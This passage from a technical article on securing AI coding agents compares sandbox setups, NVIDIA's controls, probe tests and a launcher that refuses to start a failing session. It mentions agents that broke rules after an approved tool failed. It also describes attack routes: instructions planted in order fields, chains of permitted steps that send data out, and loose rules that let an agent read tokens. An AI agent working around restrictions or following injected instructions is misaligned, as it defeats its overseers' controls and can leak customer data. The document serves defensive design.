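The layers protect against accidental leaks, opportunistic prompt injection and credentials inherited through environment variables. Apache Magpie explicitly excludes some threats, including a malicious tool server that the user has installed and an attacker who knows that the project itself contains a secret. It calls the rules against particular commands "advisory" and treats the network list as the real control.

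*RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026), the design document behind the setup, adds two further layers, one of which splits a program for GitHub operations into a reading command and a writing command. The reading command refuses every write, whatever arguments it receives, so it can safely run without a prompt. The writing command always needs confirmation. Without the split, a routine pass over thirty issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts, and few people would still be reading them carefully by the end. Both commands accept the name of the skill that is calling, but Potiuk warns against treating that name as a boundary because the agent can supply any name it likes. Report-orders and deploy-staging similarly separate reading from making changes.

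The other added layer is an optional hardware key that the developer must touch before git can sign a commit. An agent that has followed an injected instruction can prepare a commit but can't sign it alone. Each touch is valid for 15 seconds so that the developer can sign a dozen commits without touching the key for each one. However, any other signature requested in that time also goes through.

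### NVIDIA's nine controls

The three controls that NVIDIA calls mandatory appeared earlier. It also recommends six more, and together they make a useful checklist for both setups.

| NVIDIA's control | Level | Orders arrangement | Apache Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block unlisted network destinations | mandatory | yes | yes, except for commands it runs outside the sandbox |
| Block writes outside the project | mandatory | yes, on the developer's machine | for sandboxed commands, except a cache folder |
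| Block writes to configuration files | mandatory | the git proxy refuses them | through Claude Code's protections and extra rules |
| Block reads outside the project | recommended | none of the developer's other files are present | most of the home directory |
| Sandbox the editor and everything it starts | recommended | the harness, but not the editor | shell commands only |
| Use a separate kernel | recommended | no | no |
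| Ask again for every exception | recommended | no exceptions during a session | for most actions |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | recommended | brokers hold them | partly |
| Rebuild the sandbox regularly | recommended | new container for each task | no, it runs on the developer's own system |

The orders arrangement doesn't fully meet the third control. Inside the container, the agent can still change the harness's settings files, and those changes last until the task ends. Making the files read-only in the container image would mostly fix this.

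NVIDIA recommends virtual machines because containers share the host's kernel, and its *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* gives every user a virtual machine. Potiuk rejected both virtual machines and containers as a baseline because they would cut the agent off from the developer's editor and stored logins. The shop's agent needs no stored logins, so only the objection about the editor applies. Whether the shop should move to a virtual machine then depends mainly on how much code from strangers its agent runs.

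They also differ on approvals. NVIDIA wants a new approval each time an action would break an isolation rule, since one legitimate approval could otherwise cover a later attack. The 15-second touch is a deliberate exception to that principle. NVIDIA also wants company-wide prohibitions that no user can override, while Potiuk decided against blocking every request to leave the sandbox because developers would probably switch the protection off. The shop avoids this dispute because its agent has no way to ask to run a command outside the container.

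NVIDIA's reference design goes further and requires a person to approve any change the agent makes to a system. That seems excessive for a test copy that the shop can rebuild. The shop can let the agent deploy to staging freely and require a review before the code goes to production.

NVIDIA's advice on command lists has changed. In January 2026, its security team wrote that operating-system limits should make command lists redundant, except as a backup if the sandbox is misconfigured. In July, NVIDIA advised avoiding command-line tools where possible and otherwise using a strict list of permitted commands inside an isolated environment. The July advice is based mainly on agents that employees use through chat, many of which could do their jobs without a shell. NVIDIA also acknowledged in July that permitting a project's test command can amount to permitting any command. A coding agent needs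 to run tests, so the January advice suits the orders task better.

### Three kinds of probe

None of this protects the shop if a setting doesn't work. Versions of Anthropic's sandbox runtime before 0.0.16 didn't properly enforce network limits when the policy allowed no domains, the strictest possible setting, according to *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Attempting one connection would have exposed the fault, which a review of the settings file would have missed.

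Davidovich and colleagues built such attempts into Boundary-Bench. Before each agent starts, small automatic tests called probes run in its sandbox. Direct probes try forbidden operations in their plainest form. Adversarial probes try the same operations indirectly, to check that a restriction also covers the processes a command starts and the less obvious paths to a resource. Enablement probes check that permitted operations still work.

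| Kind of probe | In the orders example | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | connect to the production database; open an unlisted site; read a marker file on the developer's machine; ask deploy-staging for a production target | every attempt fails |
| Adversarial | attempt the same operations indirectly | every attempt fails |
| Enablement | fetch a known order; reinstall the version already in staging; install a package from the mirror; push to the session's branch | every attempt succeeds |

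A failed attempt shows that the boundary works only if the attempt would have succeeded without it. If the production database is down, a refused connection doesn't show that the destination list blocked it. Apache Magpie deals with the same problem for files by testing a file known to exist on the developer's machine, because a missing credential file looks like a protected one. The shop can check from outside the container that the database is up, then run the probe inside.

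When two protections block the same action, one can fail without anyone noticing. In the container, psql fails because it has no password and also because it can't reach the server. If the destination list stopped working, psql would still fail for lack of a password. Each "stops" in the earlier table therefore needs its own test. The network probe should check whether a connection opens, without trying to log in. The shop can test the read-only role from the service's account by attempting a write to a test table in production, and it can test the staging token against a disposable resource in the production account. These two tests should run outside the container, to keep the credentials out of it.

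A test of a restriction must not cause the harm that the restriction is meant to prevent. Apache Magpie tells users never to print a credential file as a test, because a broken restriction would then show the secret to the agent. Its checks test only whether the file is readable, and they list the names of environment variables without their values.

### When a probe fails

The launcher, which runs outside the container, should start the agent only after every probe has given the required result:

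```
start_session(task):
    box = new_container(task)

    for probe in PROBES:
        if run(probe, box) != probe.required_result:
            destroy(box)
            report(probe.name)
            return "session not started"

    remove_test_files(box)
    start_agent(box, task)
```

A probe that crashes or gives no clear answer counts as a failure. Boundary-Bench likewise discards a sandbox that fails a required probe and builds a new one. For the shop, one automatic retry is reasonable, but the launcher should have no option to continue after a failed probe, since a developer in a hurry would use it.

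A failed enablement probe is a reason to stop the session, even though nothing dangerous is open. An agent without a working report-orders has a reason to look for production data elsewhere, and several agents in the earlier studies broke a rule after an approved tool failed. Fixing the service first also saves the money that the agent's workarounds would cost.

In Apache Magpie's fullest check, the user starts a session and has Claude go through 18 items without repairing anything. This covers details that a short script would miss, such as whether a warning message still appears, but the agent is already running when it finds a fault. Apache Magpie recommends repeating the check after every Claude Code upgrade, in case the new version treats an old setting differently.

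Probes run at the start of a session can't detect a fault that appears an hour later. NVIDIA's reference design calls for a check before every action that the security rules are active and working. Running the full set of probes that often would slow the agent down, and reinstalling the staging version before each command would be impractical. In the orders arrangement, the destination list, the brokers and the launcher are outside the container, so the agent can't change them during a session. The shop could repeat the quick network probes every few minutes and end the session if one fails.

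### What the arrangement leaves open

The agent has permission to change staging, so a faulty deployment could corrupt or delete the test orders even if every boundary works as designed. Regular snapshots allow the orders to be restored. A subtler error could do more harm if the reviewer misses it, because the shop itself would then install it in production. For example, the agent's fix might give the right totals for every order in the tests but round tax incorrectly in another currency. NVIDIA's January guidance excludes inaccurate output from its scope and leaves it to the user.

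Permitted steps can also combine into something that nobody would have permitted. For example, the agent can read an order, write its details into the code and deploy that code to a staging server, which could then send the data out. Hegelich and colleagues tested this kind of attack on 12 sequences of five steps each. Even an idealized policy that judged every action separately missed four of them. Their own system also tracks where data came from, and it caught all 12 without blocking any of 12 ordinary tasks. They wrote the test cases themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence that their system would catch attacks they didn't think of. The four misses are stronger evidence, because even an idealized policy failed to catch those attacks. The shop has no such tracking and depends on the destination list for staging to block the last step.

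People can also write the policy incorrectly, and Apache Magpie's documentation describes several such mistakes. One form of rule against writing to a file looks valid, but Claude Code never checks it. A wildcard for the version number in a program's path also matches extra options, so it can approve a command nobody reviewed. The configuration in Potiuk's design document let sandboxed commands read GitHub's token file but blocked the agent's own reading tool from doing so. The current setup blocks both, because any sandboxed command could have copied the token.

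A direct probe would catch the rule that Claude Code ignores. It would not have caught the readable token, because the policy permitted that access by design, and an enablement probe might have confirmed that the access worked. Boundary-Bench has the same limit. Its strictest policy restricts changing files but not reading them, so an agent could pass every probe and still read every secret on the machine. Someone other than the policy's author should therefore write the probes, basing them on what the task needs and not on the settings file.

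Even that may not be enough without knowledge of the data. The shop removed the delivery note from report-orders so that customers could no longer send the agent instructions. But if the shop also sells engraved gifts and stores the engraving text in the item column, one of the four that the service returns, a customer could write an instruction there. Every probe would pass, and only someone who had looked at real orders would be likely to notice the problem.
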